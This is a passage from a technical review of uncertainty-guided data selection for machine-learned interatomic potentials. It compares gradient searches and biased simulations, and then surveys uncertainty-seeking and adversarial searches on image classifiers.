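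Two filters remove extreme structures that the search still finds. In the water runs, the first filter discarded structures with a predicted force above 40 eV/Å before labelling. The second discarded labelled structures with a reference force above 30 eV/Å, two atoms less than 0.75 Å apart, or a warning that the calculation had not converged. These limits are loose, since a force of 30 eV/Å is 150 times a target error of 200 meV/Å, so the target does more than the filters to keep structures moderate.

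#### Gradients by finite differences

CAGO estimates the gradient by changing one variable at a time, rather than by automatic differentiation. A structure with N atoms has 3N coordinates, plus six numbers for the size and shape of the simulation cell, the box that repeats in all directions. Each gradient therefore takes 3N + 6 + 1 evaluations, including one for the unchanged structure. The L-BFGS optimizer then updates the structure, using earlier steps to estimate the curvature of L.

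The method works with any potential that can compute forces, even if its software does not provide second derivatives. Developers can therefore switch to a newer potential without rewriting the search. The evaluations are independent, so they can run in batches or across several processors.

This takes more computation. A box of 64 water molecules has 192 atoms, so one gradient takes 583 evaluations, or about 7,000 for a committee of 12 networks. At 5 milliseconds each, these would take 35 seconds one after another, and a search of 50 steps would take about half an hour. A reference calculation takes about an hour, so the search time is no longer negligible and batching the evaluations matters. A box with ten times as many atoms needs about ten times as many evaluations, each taking about ten times as long.

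Cezar and colleagues justify using finite differences partly on the grounds that the full matrix of second derivatives is hard to compute, but automatic differentiation can give the gradient without that matrix. Finite differences save programming work, but for 192 atoms they probably take about a hundred times as much computation as automatic differentiation.

### A controlled test on water

To test whether the errors matched the targets, Cezar and colleagues used DNN@MB-pol as a reference. It is a neural-network potential that imitates an accurate model of water and takes little time to run. They trained 20 DeePMD networks on 500 structures from simulations at 300 to 500 kelvin. They calibrated the networks on 1,000 structures from separate simulations and started searches from 40 of these. They then compared each network's forces on the resulting structures with those of DNN@MB-pol.

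The errors landed near the target with calibration and were about twice the target without it. The fitted formula predicts nearly the same ratio at a disagreement of 100 meV/Å.

The control worked for target errors up to about 200 meV/Å. Beyond that, the calibration was less reliable because few of the labelled structures had errors that large. Developers could extend the range by adding strongly distorted structures to the calibration set, but they would have to label them first.

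Good calibration needed about 10 networks, whereas the search itself worked with only a few. One likely reason is that the disagreement among a few networks is noisy. If the networks' predictions are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from three networks is typically off by about half, and one estimated from ten by about a quarter. The search adds up the contributions of many atoms, so these estimation errors partly cancel. The calibration constants also depend on the number of networks, so constants fitted for 20 networks do not suit a group of three.

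This test favoured the method in two ways. DNN@MB-pol is a DeePMD network with the same kind of architecture as the 20 networks, so no limitation of the architecture would make them all miss some feature of the reference. With real quantum-mechanical forces as the reference, the networks could share more error. The searches also started from the same structures used for calibration. The test therefore shows that CAGO can control the error near well-sampled liquid water, but not how well it can do so in a new material.

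#### Choosing a target

Other active-learning methods also have to decide how uncertain a structure should be. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* lists thresholds on force disagreement from earlier work, which range from 0.2 to 0.4 eV/Å in one group of methods and from 1 to 2 eV/Å in another. CAGO's target of 200 meV/Å matches the lowest of these, and the higher thresholds are well outside the region where its calibration held.

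A developer can also aim for moderate uncertainty by selecting frames from a simulation instead of running a gradient search. *Direct Simulation of LiNi0.8Mn0.1Co0.1O2 Transport Properties* (2026) did this for a battery material with a committee of four networks. For the first 20 rounds, it used a criterion on the largest force disagreement of any atom to exclude unphysical structures. This is simpler than CAGO, but it can only find structures that the simulation has already produced.

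### Training from a few structures

Cezar and colleagues then used CAGO to train potentials for liquid water, starting from a single structure of 64 molecules. The reference was a computationally demanding version of DFT, and each committee had 12 networks. In each of the first two rounds, they started five searches from known structures. From the third round on, they ran short molecular dynamics simulations with the current networks and started searches from 20 of the simulated frames.

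They repeated the experiment with DeePMD and with Allegro, a newer architecture that represents directions as well as distances between atoms. To test stability, they ran three 2-nanosecond simulations of 256 water molecules with each network. A network passed if no two atoms in any of its simulations came closer than 0.4 ångströms and the density stayed between a quarter and twice its starting value.

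Allegro networks became stable at about 80 training structures. DeePMD networks needed about 220 with a target of 200 meV/Å and about 350 with the other target tested. The target can therefore matter a great deal, although two runs are too few to find the best target. The network mattered at least as much, since DeePMD needed roughly three to four times as many structures as Allegro.

The stability test is lenient, because 0.4 ångströms is less than half the length of the bond between oxygen and hydrogen in water. A simulation could pass even if the liquid was badly distorted, so the researchers also checked the density, the diffusion of the molecules and the arrangement of neighbouring oxygen atoms. In early rounds, many networks placed oxygen atoms too close together, but this error disappeared as the training data grew. For Allegro, all these properties settled at around 80 training structures.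 For DeePMD, they varied more, but only by a few percent.

The second system was UiO-66, a porous crystal of zirconium clusters and organic links, with water in its pores. Training started from 11 structures, one of liquid water and ten of UiO-66 with different amounts of water. Most properties of the wet crystal settled after about 250 structures. But the published averages include only the stable networks, and the test simulations covered only the wettest of the ten crystals, which was 45% water by weight.

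These runs had much less calibration data than the controlled test. CAGO reserves 10% of the labelled structures for calibration, which is eight out of 80, compared with 1,000 in the controlled test. Each water structure supplies 576 force components, but these are not independent examples. The first rounds had almost no calibration data. The stable potentials show that the procedure worked as a whole, but not that the searches found structures with the chosen size of error.

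### How much data the search saves

Cezar and colleagues write that CAGO needs only hundreds of structures, where earlier work typically needed many thousands. They compare their results with those of other studies, which differ from theirs in much more than the search.

For water, CAGO can be compared with *Forces are not Enough* (2022), a benchmark of nine types of network. In that benchmark, a DeePMD-type network trained on 10,000 structures ran stably for an average of 0.247 nanoseconds, while CAGO's test simulations lasted 2 nanoseconds. But the benchmark stopped every simulation at 0.5 nanoseconds, and it judged stability differently, by how far the arrangement of the atoms departed from that in real trajectories of the reference. Its training structures were random frames from a single simulation at 300 kelvin, and many were probably very similar. Nobody had tried to keep their number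 small.

In the same benchmark, nine types of network were trained on the same 10,000 structures, and their simulations lasted between 0.007 nanoseconds and the full 0.5. NequIP, which treats directions in a similar way to Allegro, completed all five of its runs. GemNet-T had the lowest force error, but its simulations lasted only 0.025 nanoseconds. A comparison between Allegro with CAGO and an older network with random frames therefore cannot separate the effect of the search from that of the network.

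For UiO-66, Cezar and colleagues refer to Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues' zeolite test, which used about 18,000 structures. That potential had to cover 66 zeolites, so the average was about 273 structures per zeolite, close to the roughly 250 that CAGO needed for one framework. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues also did not try to find the smallest sufficient starting set.

The other comparison is with *Learning a reactive potential for silica-water through uncertainty attribution*, whose training set contained 400,000 energies and forces, according to Cezar and colleagues. That work used three networks and a search that maximizes uncertainty, and it trained on small clusters of molecules. Its potential had to describe chemical reactions between silica and water, which involve a much wider range of structures than water at room temperature. Small clusters also contain less information per structure.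 Eighty boxes of 64 water molecules supply about 46,000 force components, while 80 ammonia molecules supply 960.

Methods that select structures by disagreement without following its gradient offer a closer comparison. *Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning* (2020) trained eight networks on liquid water at 300 kelvin, repeatedly adding the ten frames on which they disagreed most. The improvement levelled off after about 100 structures. *Machine learning potentials for complex aqueous systems made simple* (Schran, Thiemann and colleagues, 2021) used a similar procedure for six systems, including water in nanotubes and on titanium dioxide. Each system needed roughly 300 structures.

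| Work | System | Training structures | How the researchers obtained them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cezar and colleagues | Liquid water | About 80 (Allegro), 220 or 350 (DeePMD) | Searches from one structure and later simulation frames |
| *Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning* | Liquid water | 111 | Highest disagreement in an existing DFT simulation |
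| Schran and colleagues | Six systems containing water | About 300 each | Highest disagreement in a DFT simulation of each |
| *Forces are not Enough* | Liquid water | 10,000 | Random frames from one simulation |

The first three rows are much closer to one another than to the last, so most of the apparent saving over random frames does not require a gradient search. However, the second and third methods chose their structures from simulations that used DFT at every step. The first of these simulations lasted 300 picoseconds, or about 300,000 DFT calculations at one femtosecond per step. CAGO needs no such simulation, which is an advantage when each reference calculation is slow.

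Selecting frames by disagreement can also avoid long DFT simulations once a reasonable potential exists. In its second stage, *Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning* generated candidates with its own networks and ran DFT only on the selected frames. About 250 calculations were enough to extend the potential to eight new conditions, including ice and hot water. CAGO may therefore help most at the beginning, when the networks are too unreliable to run simulations.

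The evidence for porous crystals is similar. Chepkasov and colleagues describe potentials for two frameworks, ZIF-8 and MOF-5, that stayed stable at 1,000 kelvin after training on a few hundred structures. The selection method used only bond lengths, angles and cell shapes, not uncertainty. These frameworks contained no water, so they were probably easier to learn than wet UiO-66.

Neither the paper by Cezar and colleagues nor its supplement reports a run without the search that uses the same networks, starting structure and number of labels. Such a run would be simple because, from the third round on, each search starts from a simulation frame that could be labelled directly. Comparing the results would show what the search adds. A second run could maximize the disagreement from the same frames, to show whether aiming for a moderate error works better. Chepkasov and colleagues recommend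 this kind of comparison for active learning in general, with accuracy measured on the physical properties that the potential is meant to predict.

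## Steering a simulation towards uncertain configurations

In later rounds, Cezar and colleagues ran an ordinary simulation and then started searches from its frames. The search can also happen during the simulation, with the gradient of the uncertainty acting on the atoms as an extra force.

Let E be the predicted energy, U the uncertainty and κ a number that sets the strength of the bias. The simulation uses the biased energy

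E_biased = E − κU,

so the force on atom i becomes

F_biased,i = F_i + κ ∇_i U,

where ∇_i is the gradient with respect to that atom's position. The first term pulls the atoms towards lower predicted energy, and the second pushes them towards higher uncertainty. A thermostat adds random motion and removes excess heat, as in an ordinary simulation. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, the program stops the run and sends the structure to the reference.

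Over a long run with constant κ, the simulation visits a configuration with a probability proportional to

exp(−E/kT) · exp(κU/kT).

The first factor is the Boltzmann weight, which the direct search also uses. The second makes uncertain configurations more likely. At room temperature, a bias that lowers a configuration's energy by 0.1 electronvolts makes that configuration almost 50 times as likely.

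### How strong the bias can be

The bias has little effect when it is weak and breaks structures when it is strong. Suppose a particle has the predicted energy x² and the uncertainty 0.1|x|³. Subtracting κ times the uncertainty gives the biased energy x² − 0.1κ|x|³, which has a well at x = 0 but falls without limit at large |x|. The barrier between these regions peaks at |x| = 20/(3κ), with a height of 400/(27κ²). The table gives values for kT = 1.

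| Bias strength κ | Distance to the top of the barrier | Height of the barrier | Boltzmann weight at the top, relative to the well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 | 14.8 | 0.00004% |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.7 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.93 | 40% |

Doubling the bias cuts the barrier to a quarter. The particle practically never leaves the well at κ = 1, but at κ = 4 it leaves almost at once, and nothing then stops it from moving farther away. In a molecule, the atoms would collide or fly apart.

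A suitable κ depends on the size of U, which changes whenever developers retrain the models. Some programs therefore record the bias force and the predicted force over recent steps, and adjust κ so that the bias force is, on average, a chosen fraction of the predicted force. *ACEpotentials.jl* (2023), which describes a software package for fitting potentials, gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the usual fraction.

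### Uncertainty-driven dynamics

Kulichenko, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven dynamics for active learning of interatomic potentials*, limited the bias by giving it a Gaussian shape:

E_bias = A [exp(−ρ²/(2B²)) − 1].

Here ρ is the standard deviation of the energies predicted by an ensemble of networks, divided by the square root of the number of atoms. The simulation adds E_bias to the mean predicted energy. The bias is zero where the predictions agree and approaches −A as ρ grows, so it never lowers the energy by more than A. It is steepest at ρ = B and exerts little force when ρ is much larger than B.

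The user has to choose both constants, A and B. Kulichenko and colleagues recommend making A at least comparable to the energy barriers of interest. If B is too small, the bias forces completely disrupt the motion, and if it is too large, they have little effect. The bias adds almost no computation if the whole ensemble already runs at every step.

Their clearest test used acetylacetone, a small molecule in which a proton can jump between two oxygen atoms. They took an existing ensemble, ANI-1x, whose training data contained no bond-breaking reactions, and counted the jumps in 0.5-nanosecond simulations. At 350 kelvin, an unbiased simulation produced none and a biased one produced 90. An unbiased simulation at 620 kelvin produced 48.

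Heating also disturbed the rest of the molecule. The lengths of the carbon–hydrogen bonds in the methyl groups had a standard deviation of 0.04 ångströms at 620 kelvin, compared with 0.03 in both simulations at 350 kelvin. The bias mainly affected the jumping proton, because the networks had already learned how the other bonds stretch. The test shows that the bias can reach a missing transition, but the test did not include retraining the networks on the structures the bias found.

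They did so for glycine, using each of four sampling methods to add 1,280 structures to an initial 125. They did not switch on the bias until the 15th round, because the early networks could have driven the molecule into unphysical shapes.

| Sampling | Structures in a high-energy region of the map |
|---|---|
| Unbiased, 350 K | 105 |
| Biased, 350 K | 289 |
| Unbiased, 600 K | 290 |
| Unbiased, 1,000 K | 394 |

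By this count, heating to 600 kelvin did as well as the bias but needed many more simulation steps. On 50,000 structures from an ordinary simulation at 400 kelvin, all four potentials had errors below 0.3 kcal/mol, and the one trained on unbiased data at 350 kelvin was the most accurate by about 0.11 kcal/mol. The potential trained on biased data did best on structures that the other three methods had collected. The bias therefore gave a more versatile potential for the same number of labels, but one that was slightly less accurate near the energy minimum.

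### Hyperactive learning

van der Oord, Sachs and colleagues (2022), in *Hyperactive Learning for Data-Driven Interatomic Potentials*, developed the same idea independently and published it at almost the same time. They subtract κσ from the energy, where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted energy, and adjust κ automatically. The formula comes from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for minimising a function that is expensive to evaluate. One such method next tries the point where the predicted value minus a multiple of its uncertainty is lowest.

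The potentials are linear, meaning that the energy is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the atomic positions. A committee consists of several sets of weights for the same functions. The program computes these functions once per step, so the committee adds almost no computation. The program requests a DFT calculation when the committee members' disagreement about the force on any atom is large relative to the force itself.

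The comparison with unbiased active learning used a short chain of polyethylene glycol (PEG) with two repeating units. Both methods started from 20 structures and explored at 500 kelvin. Each potential was then tested in 100 ordinary simulations of a million steps, and the measure was how long the least stable simulation lasted.

With the bias force at 20% of the predicted force, the potential completed the full million steps after about a tenth as much exploratory simulation as without a bias. Both the biased and unbiased runs needed about 80 rounds, each ending in a DFT calculation, so the bias reduced simulation time but not the number of labels. At 25%, structures with extremely high energies entered the training data and the resulting potential was unstable, so the bias could not be raised much above 20%, the best setting.

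A second experiment gives better evidence that the bias finds failures heating misses. The researchers trained a potential for a chain of four units on 750 structures from a simulation at 500 kelvin, then used hyperactive learning to collect 200 more. In most of these, the chain had folded so that its ends formed hydrogen bonds. This shape has low energy, but ordinary simulations rarely produce it because only the two ends can form such bonds. The table shows energy errors in meV.

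| Training data | Test structures from 500 K | Test structures from 800 K | Structures found with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 K only | 49.2 | 72.7 | 310.9 |
| 500 K, plus 250 structures from 800 K | 48.8 | 67.6 | 311.9 |
| 500 K, plus the 200 found with the bias | 41.6 | 67.9 | 47.8 (training error) |

Training on data from the hotter simulation did not change the error on the folded chains. The 47.8 in the last row is not a test result, because that potential was trained on the same structures. However, its error on the independent structures from 500 kelvin fell from 49.2 to 41.6.

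### A bias that deforms the simulation cell

Forces on atoms do not directly change the size or shape of the simulation cell. That matters for crystals that swell or shrink, since the potential may fail at volumes missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials* therefore adds a bias stress. If ε describes a small stretch or shear of the cell and V is its volume, the biased stress is

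S_biased = S − (κ/V) ∇_ε U,

where S is the stress that the potential predicts. The cell then tends to deform in whichever way increases the uncertainty. The uncertainty comes from a single network's tangent features, so the method needs no ensemble.

The researchers tested it on MIL-53(Al), a porous crystal that switches between a closed form, with a cell volume of about 830 cubic ångströms, and an open form, with a volume of about 1,419. One baseline was metadynamics, which adds energy to places a simulation has already visited to push it elsewhere along a variable the user picks, in this case one describing the cell. The errors below are for simulations at 600 kelvin, averaged over three runs.

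| Source of the training structures | Energy error (meV/atom) | Force error (eV/Å) | Stress error (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, no pressure | 1.17 | 0.058 | 91 |
| Unbiased, 250 MPa | 0.57 | 0.052 | 43 |
| Metadynamics, no pressure | 0.58 | 0.058 | 75 |
| Biased, no pressure | 0.57 | 0.051 | 37 |

Compared with an unbiased simulation at zero pressure, the bias more than halved the stress error, but compressing the crystal at 250 MPa achieved most of the same improvement. Metadynamics performed better until about 200 structures, though its training procedure differed in other ways. Metadynamics also covered the range of volumes more evenly. The biased simulations sampled small volumes more, where the other potentials made their largest errors, and the open form less, because data on the closed form were already enough to describe the open form well.

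The same work also tested bias forces on alanine dipeptide. At 300 kelvin, the bias cut the energy error from 30.3 to 2.0 meV per atom. An unbiased simulation at 1,200 kelvin reached 1.5 meV per atom, but the comparison favours it because the test structures also came from a simulation at 1,200 kelvin. A user who knows a suitable temperature or pressure may therefore gain little from the bias, but it can work without that knowledge and at a temperature less likely to destroy the molecule.

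That result depended on leaving the hydrogen atoms unbiased. When the bias also acted on hydrogen, the simulations covered 87% of the map of rotation angles instead of 94%, and the energy error was 5.1 meV per atom. Biasing hydrogen mostly distorts bonds, which raises the uncertainty quickly and can end a run before the molecule has changed its overall shape.

### Uncertainty as a collective variable

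A bias energy pushes only where the uncertainty has a slope. After a few rounds of training, the uncertainty is low throughout the familiar basins, and a simulation may stay inside them. Tan, Dietschreit and Gómez-Bombarelli instead treated the uncertainty as a collective variable and applied an existing method for moving a simulation along such variables. They attached U by a spring to an imaginary particle at position λ:

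E_ext = E + kT (U − λ)²/(2w²) + V(λ).

A smaller w makes the spring stiffer. The program builds V(λ) during the run by averaging the force on λ and applying the opposite force. This lets the particle drift freely between low and high values, pulling the uncertainty with it. The simulation can return to a familiar region and leave by a different route, whereas −κU always pushes towards more uncertainty. U also does not need the units or size of an energy. A second boost, independent of the uncertainty, raises the lowest energies, which makes the barriers easier to cross.

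The test molecule was again alanine dipeptide, with a classical force field as the reference. Training began with 100 structures, mostly from one energy basin, and a Gaussian mixture estimated the uncertainty. Within seven rounds, short simulations at 300 and 500 kelvin had reached the other main basin. The whole experiment used fewer than 7,000 labelled structures.

The baseline used the same uncertainty as a plain bias energy. Even in the best of five repeats, it left the half of the map with positive φ largely unexplored, and after three rounds it found few new structures. The force error also stayed higher.

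This comparison is less decisive than it looks. The baseline lacked the second boost, which by itself considerably widened the explored region when the researchers added it to their own method. The baseline's bias strength also rose by a fixed 30% per round, without the automatic rescaling that hyperactive learning uses to keep the bias force from fading. Because the baseline found fewer new structures, its potentials probably had less training data.

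The choice of uncertainty measure also made a large difference in this experiment. With an ensemble of five networks, the disagreement stayed near 0.01 eV/Å in familiar regions and then rose almost like a step. A spring with w = 0.2 was too loose to move the simulation anywhere new, while 0.05 and 0.1 broke the molecule immediately. Only 0.15 gave a usable balance, and even then the ensemble had explored much less than the Gaussian mixture after ten rounds. The mixture's uncertainty rises more smoothly, so the simulation can follow it gradually. In the direct searches on silica, however, the ensemble had worked better than the mixture.

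### Pretrained potentials

These four methods date from 2022 to 2024, when developers mostly trained a new potential for each material. Chepkasov and colleagues report that many now start from a large pretrained potential and use active learning to choose data for fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning adds the risk that the potential loses accuracy on its original domain. Training an ensemble of these large models also takes a lot of compute, so a bias needs an uncertainty estimate that a single model can provide.

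Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, built such a measure into a family of pretrained potentials called GRACE. For each atom, the program finds the nearest cluster of training atoms of the same element and computes

γ = (1/θ) √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z is the atom's list of features, and μ and Σ are the centre and spread of the cluster. The constant θ places γ = 1 near the edge of the training data, so that only 2% to 5% of the training atoms lie above it. Computing γ adds from under 1% to about 6% to the time of a simulation, and computing its gradient raises this to about 30% for the smaller models.

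They tested the bias on aluminium, using the same number of labels with and without it. Starting from 50 structures at 300 and 500 kelvin, they added 200 from either an unbiased simulation or hyperactive learning at 300 kelvin, then continued training the same small potential on each set. A large GRACE model labelled the structures in place of DFT. They updated the clusters after each new structure, which lowered γ nearby and sent the simulation elsewhere without retraining.

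| Test structures | Force error after unbiased sampling (meV/Å) | Force error after biased sampling (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal at 1,100 K | 13.7 | 8.7 |
| Liquid | 37.9 | 18.4 |

Below about 700 kelvin, the potential trained on unbiased data was instead slightly more accurate. Two complete repeats gave the same pattern. The unbiased simulation only continued the initial sampling, so the test does not show whether a hotter unbiased simulation would have closed the gap in accuracy, as it did for alanine dipeptide.

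Lysogorskiy and colleagues have so far shown only that the bias finds larger errors in a large pretrained model. They started simulations from 40 chemically varied structures at 1,000 kelvin while gradually expanding the cell, with and without the bias, and checked the results with DFT. The mean force error was 0.83 eV/Å on structures from the biased simulations and 0.39 eV/Å on the others. DFT calculations also failed to finish more often for the biased simulations (16 of 94, compared with 7 of 76 without the bias). The researchers did not retrain the model on these data.

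An uncertainty bias may do little to help a simulation sample slow motions. *Enhanced Representation-Based Sampling for the Efficient Generation of Datasets* points out that forces between molecules in a liquid are much weaker than those within a molecule. If a potential underestimates a weak force, the error is small in absolute terms, so a well-calibrated uncertainty will be small too. The bias then mostly makes the stiff bonds vibrate. In a viscous ionic liquid, sampling by structural novelty gave up to twice the mean squared displacement of the best uncertainty-driven run. Greater movement does not prove that the data are better, but a simulation in which the molecules hardly move cannot supply varied data on how they pass one another.

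### Biased simulation and direct optimisation

The direct search and the biased simulation both combine the predicted force with the gradient of an uncertainty. The main difference is that the simulation also has random thermal motion. Gradient ascent stops where the force and the gradient cancel, even if a much more uncertain region lies just beyond a barrier. A simulation at the same point keeps moving and may cross the barrier. Direct searches usually address this by starting from many seeds, which helps only if some of them are on the same side of the barrier as the more uncertain region.

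Thermal motion also makes the structures more realistic, because every bond and angle vibrates about as much as it would in use. A direct search changes the coordinates that raise the uncertainty and may leave the rest almost as they were in the seed. For alanine dipeptide, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues needed one kind of search to find new shapes and another to add vibrations around them. A biased simulation does both at once, but it can still fall into the same false wells as the direct search because it relies on the same predicted energy.

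The direct search needs far fewer steps than a simulation. It took 60 for ammonia, while the glycine simulations of Kulichenko and colleagues could run for up to 200,000. At 5 milliseconds per step, 200,000 steps take about 17 minutes for each network. If a reference calculation takes an hour, this difference in speed matters less than how useful each labelled structure is. Speed matters more for large systems and slow pretrained models. The direct search also has an advantage in the first rounds, when the potential may be too inaccurate to keep a simulation stable.

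Both approaches can aim for moderate uncertainty, CAGO through its target and a biased simulation through its stopping threshold. CAGO's target applies to every atom, but the threshold usually applies to the most uncertain atom, so the rest of the structure may resemble the training data.

None of the works discussed here compares the two approaches with equal resources. Tan, Dietschreit and Gómez-Bombarelli write that direct optimisation had produced structures that were too distorted or too similar to one another, but they compare only different kinds of simulation in their experiments. Comparing results across papers does not settle the question either, because the setups differ. On alanine dipeptide, the direct search started from 10,000 structures and the collective-variable method from 100, and the two used different networks and reference force fields. A fair test would give both methods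 the same network, starting data and number of labels, measure the computing time of each, and evaluate the retrained potentials on simulations that neither method had helped to select.

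## Uncertainty-seeking search in classifiers and other machine learning

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class. Pixel values are continuous, so a search can follow a gradient through them as it does through atomic positions. The reference is usually a label assigned by a person, and it normally stays valid after a small change to the input, unlike the correct answer in regression.

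### DeepXplore

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, used input gradients to find disagreements between networks four years before Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues did so for molecules. Their search starts from a seed that all the networks put in the same class c. The program picks one network j at random and changes the input x to increase

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x),

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The sum keeps the other networks at their original answer, while the term with λ₁ pushes network j away from it. The last term, f_n, is the output of a neuron that no test input has activated so far, and is there to make the inputs more varied. The search stops as soon as the networks predict different classes.

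For two networks with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, the objective is the difference between two probabilities. Its gradient is usually nonzero even where the probabilities are equal, so the search can start there without the random displacement that a search on the variance needs.

Pei and colleagues restricted the changes to keep the inputs realistic. In most of the image tests, the search could only make the whole image brighter or darker. For Android apps, it could only add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so the app would keep working. In one example, slightly darkening a picture of a road made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left.

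The researchers tested three networks on each of five data sets, with 2,000 seeds per run.

| Data | Differences found for each network |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 827 to 1,968 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Road images with steering angles | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| PDF files, harmless or malicious | 789 to 1,253 |
| Android apps, harmless or malicious | 2,000 |

Pei and colleagues decided which of the disagreeing networks was wrong by majority vote, which gives the wrong label whenever most of the networks share an error. They also warn that the number of differences is a poor measure of quality, because many can have the same cause. The λ₂ term addressed this problem. In one run on the digits, it raised the average change to the seed image (the sum of all pixel changes) from 238 to 283, but lowered the number of differences from 871 to 776.

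The search was slow or failed when the networks were too alike. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit classifier with variants of itself. When the training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It took 616 steps on average when they differed by 100 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000. Adding one filter to each layer had a much larger effect, reducing the average to 70 steps. An ensemble may therefore fail to reveal errors because its members are nearly copies of one another.

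### Climbing uncertainty instead of the loss

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*, searched with a single network. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random neurons while the network makes a prediction, so that each run uses a slightly different network. They ran each image 50 times, computed the variance of the probability for each class, and averaged the variances over the classes to get the uncertainty U. The simplest attack then takes one step:

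x_new = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ U).

This is the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues with U in place of the loss. Unlike the loss, U can be computed without the correct label. A stronger version takes several smaller steps, never moves a pixel by more than ε in total, and stops when the predicted class changes. A hybrid adds a step along the gradient of the loss to each step along the gradient of U.

The table shows how often each attack changed the label of an image that the network had classified correctly.

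| Attack | Digits | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, one step | 47.3% | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| Uncertainty, one step | 47.8% | 62.7% | 69.8% |
| Loss, several steps | 82.6% | 82.9% | 88.1% |
| Uncertainty, several steps | 75.7% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Hybrid, several steps | 85.4% | 89.9% | 90.0% |

Uncertainty was almost as good as the loss for finding errors, even though it does not depend on the correct label. The gradients of uncertainty and loss point in similar directions. For one digit, their signs agreed on 693 of 784 pixels.

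This similarity also makes the hybrid's advantage harder to interpret. The hybrid moves a pixel twice as far per step where the signs agree and leaves it unchanged where they differ. In another example, the hybrid changed the label after two steps, while the other attacks took four. A loss-based attack with twice the step size could have done the same, so a fair comparison would include one.

In these experiments, a search succeeds when a small change to a known image makes the classifier mislabel it. For the photographs, ε was smaller than the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. The atomistic searches, by contrast, try to reach configurations unlike any in the training data. A high success rate on images therefore shows that following uncertainty leads to nearby decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes, but not that it leads to unexplored regions of input space.

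A search on the variance of a classifier's probabilities will favour boundaries over regions where the network is confident, even if it had no training data there, partly because of how the classifier turns its internal score z into a probability. With two classes, the probability is usually p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and a small change Δz changes p by about p(1 − p)Δz. Suppose dropout makes z vary with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of p is then about 0.25 at p = 0.5, but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. The variance is about 640 times smaller in the second case, although the scores vary just as much.

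Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, measured uncertainty by moving each input back and forth along the sign of the loss gradient and recording how much the predictions changed. Inputs near a decision boundary switched class and so counted as uncertain. This method can catch ambiguous inputs, but not unfamiliar inputs far from any boundary.

#### Choosing which pixels to change

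Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues (2021), in *Localized Uncertainty Attacks*, used uncertainty only to choose where to change an image. They trained a second network to produce a mask ω, which marks the pixels that the attack may alter. The objective has three parts:

U(ω ⊙ x) + loss(x′) − λ‖ω‖₁,

where ω ⊙ x is the image with the unmarked pixels set to zero, x′ is the altered image, and the last term penalises large masks. The uncertainty U selects the pixels, but the attack still climbs the loss to find the changes themselves.

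Here U is the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is high when the models disagree and zero when they give the same prediction, even if that prediction is ambiguous. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. If two models both give "cat" and "dog" 50% each, the average and individual predictions all have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. If one model gives "cat" 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%, the average is still 50% each, but the individual entropies are zero, so the mutual information is 0.69.

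On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, a standard attack reduced accuracy from 92.2% to zero with or without the mask. The mask lowered the share of altered pixel values from 87% to 55%. With an attack that shifts colours, the mask lowered this share from almost 100% to 56%, and accuracy under attack was slightly higher, at 65.7% instead of 63.8%. Changes in uncertain parts of an image are therefore enough to cause most of the errors, but these results do not show how often gradient ascent on the uncertainty would find them.

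### Following the gradient downwards

The gradient that raises an uncertainty measure also shows how to lower it. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, wrote both directions as one problem:

minimise γ · U(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ < ε,

where δ is the change to the input. With γ = −1, the result is an underconfidence attack, which raises the uncertainty and could flood human reviewers with cases that need no review. With γ = 1, it is an overconfidence attack, which lowers the uncertainty so that unreliable predictions pass unchecked. Uncertainty-seeking search has the same form as the underconfidence attack, but a developer uses it to find inputs worth labelling.

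Ledda and colleagues tested only the overconfidence attack. On CIFAR-10 images, changes of up to 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range) reduced the variance of an ensemble of five networks to about 10⁻⁶ without lowering accuracy. Networks trained with dropout started from a similar variance, but it fell only to about 10⁻⁴. The ensemble was the least robust of the methods tested, and Ledda and colleagues suggest that more members would help. An attack on the ensemble only has to bring the predictions of five fixed networks together, whereas dropout produces a different set of networks each time.

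They then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, a data set with different classes. The networks were trained only on the CIFAR-10 classes, so any label they gave to a CIFAR-100 image was wrong. Without an attack, uncertainty indicated reasonably well which images to reject. After the researchers altered the CIFAR-100 images enough, the networks' uncertainty was lower on those images than on the CIFAR-10 images.

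A model can therefore be wrong about an input while its uncertainty is low. A search for higher uncertainty moves away from such inputs, and a filter that drops low-uncertainty results would discard any it found. The experiment does not show how common these inputs are, because the researchers constructed them deliberately. A developer could look for them the same way, by starting from an input the model is known to get wrong and adjusting it to lower the uncertainty.

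#### The effect of adversarial training

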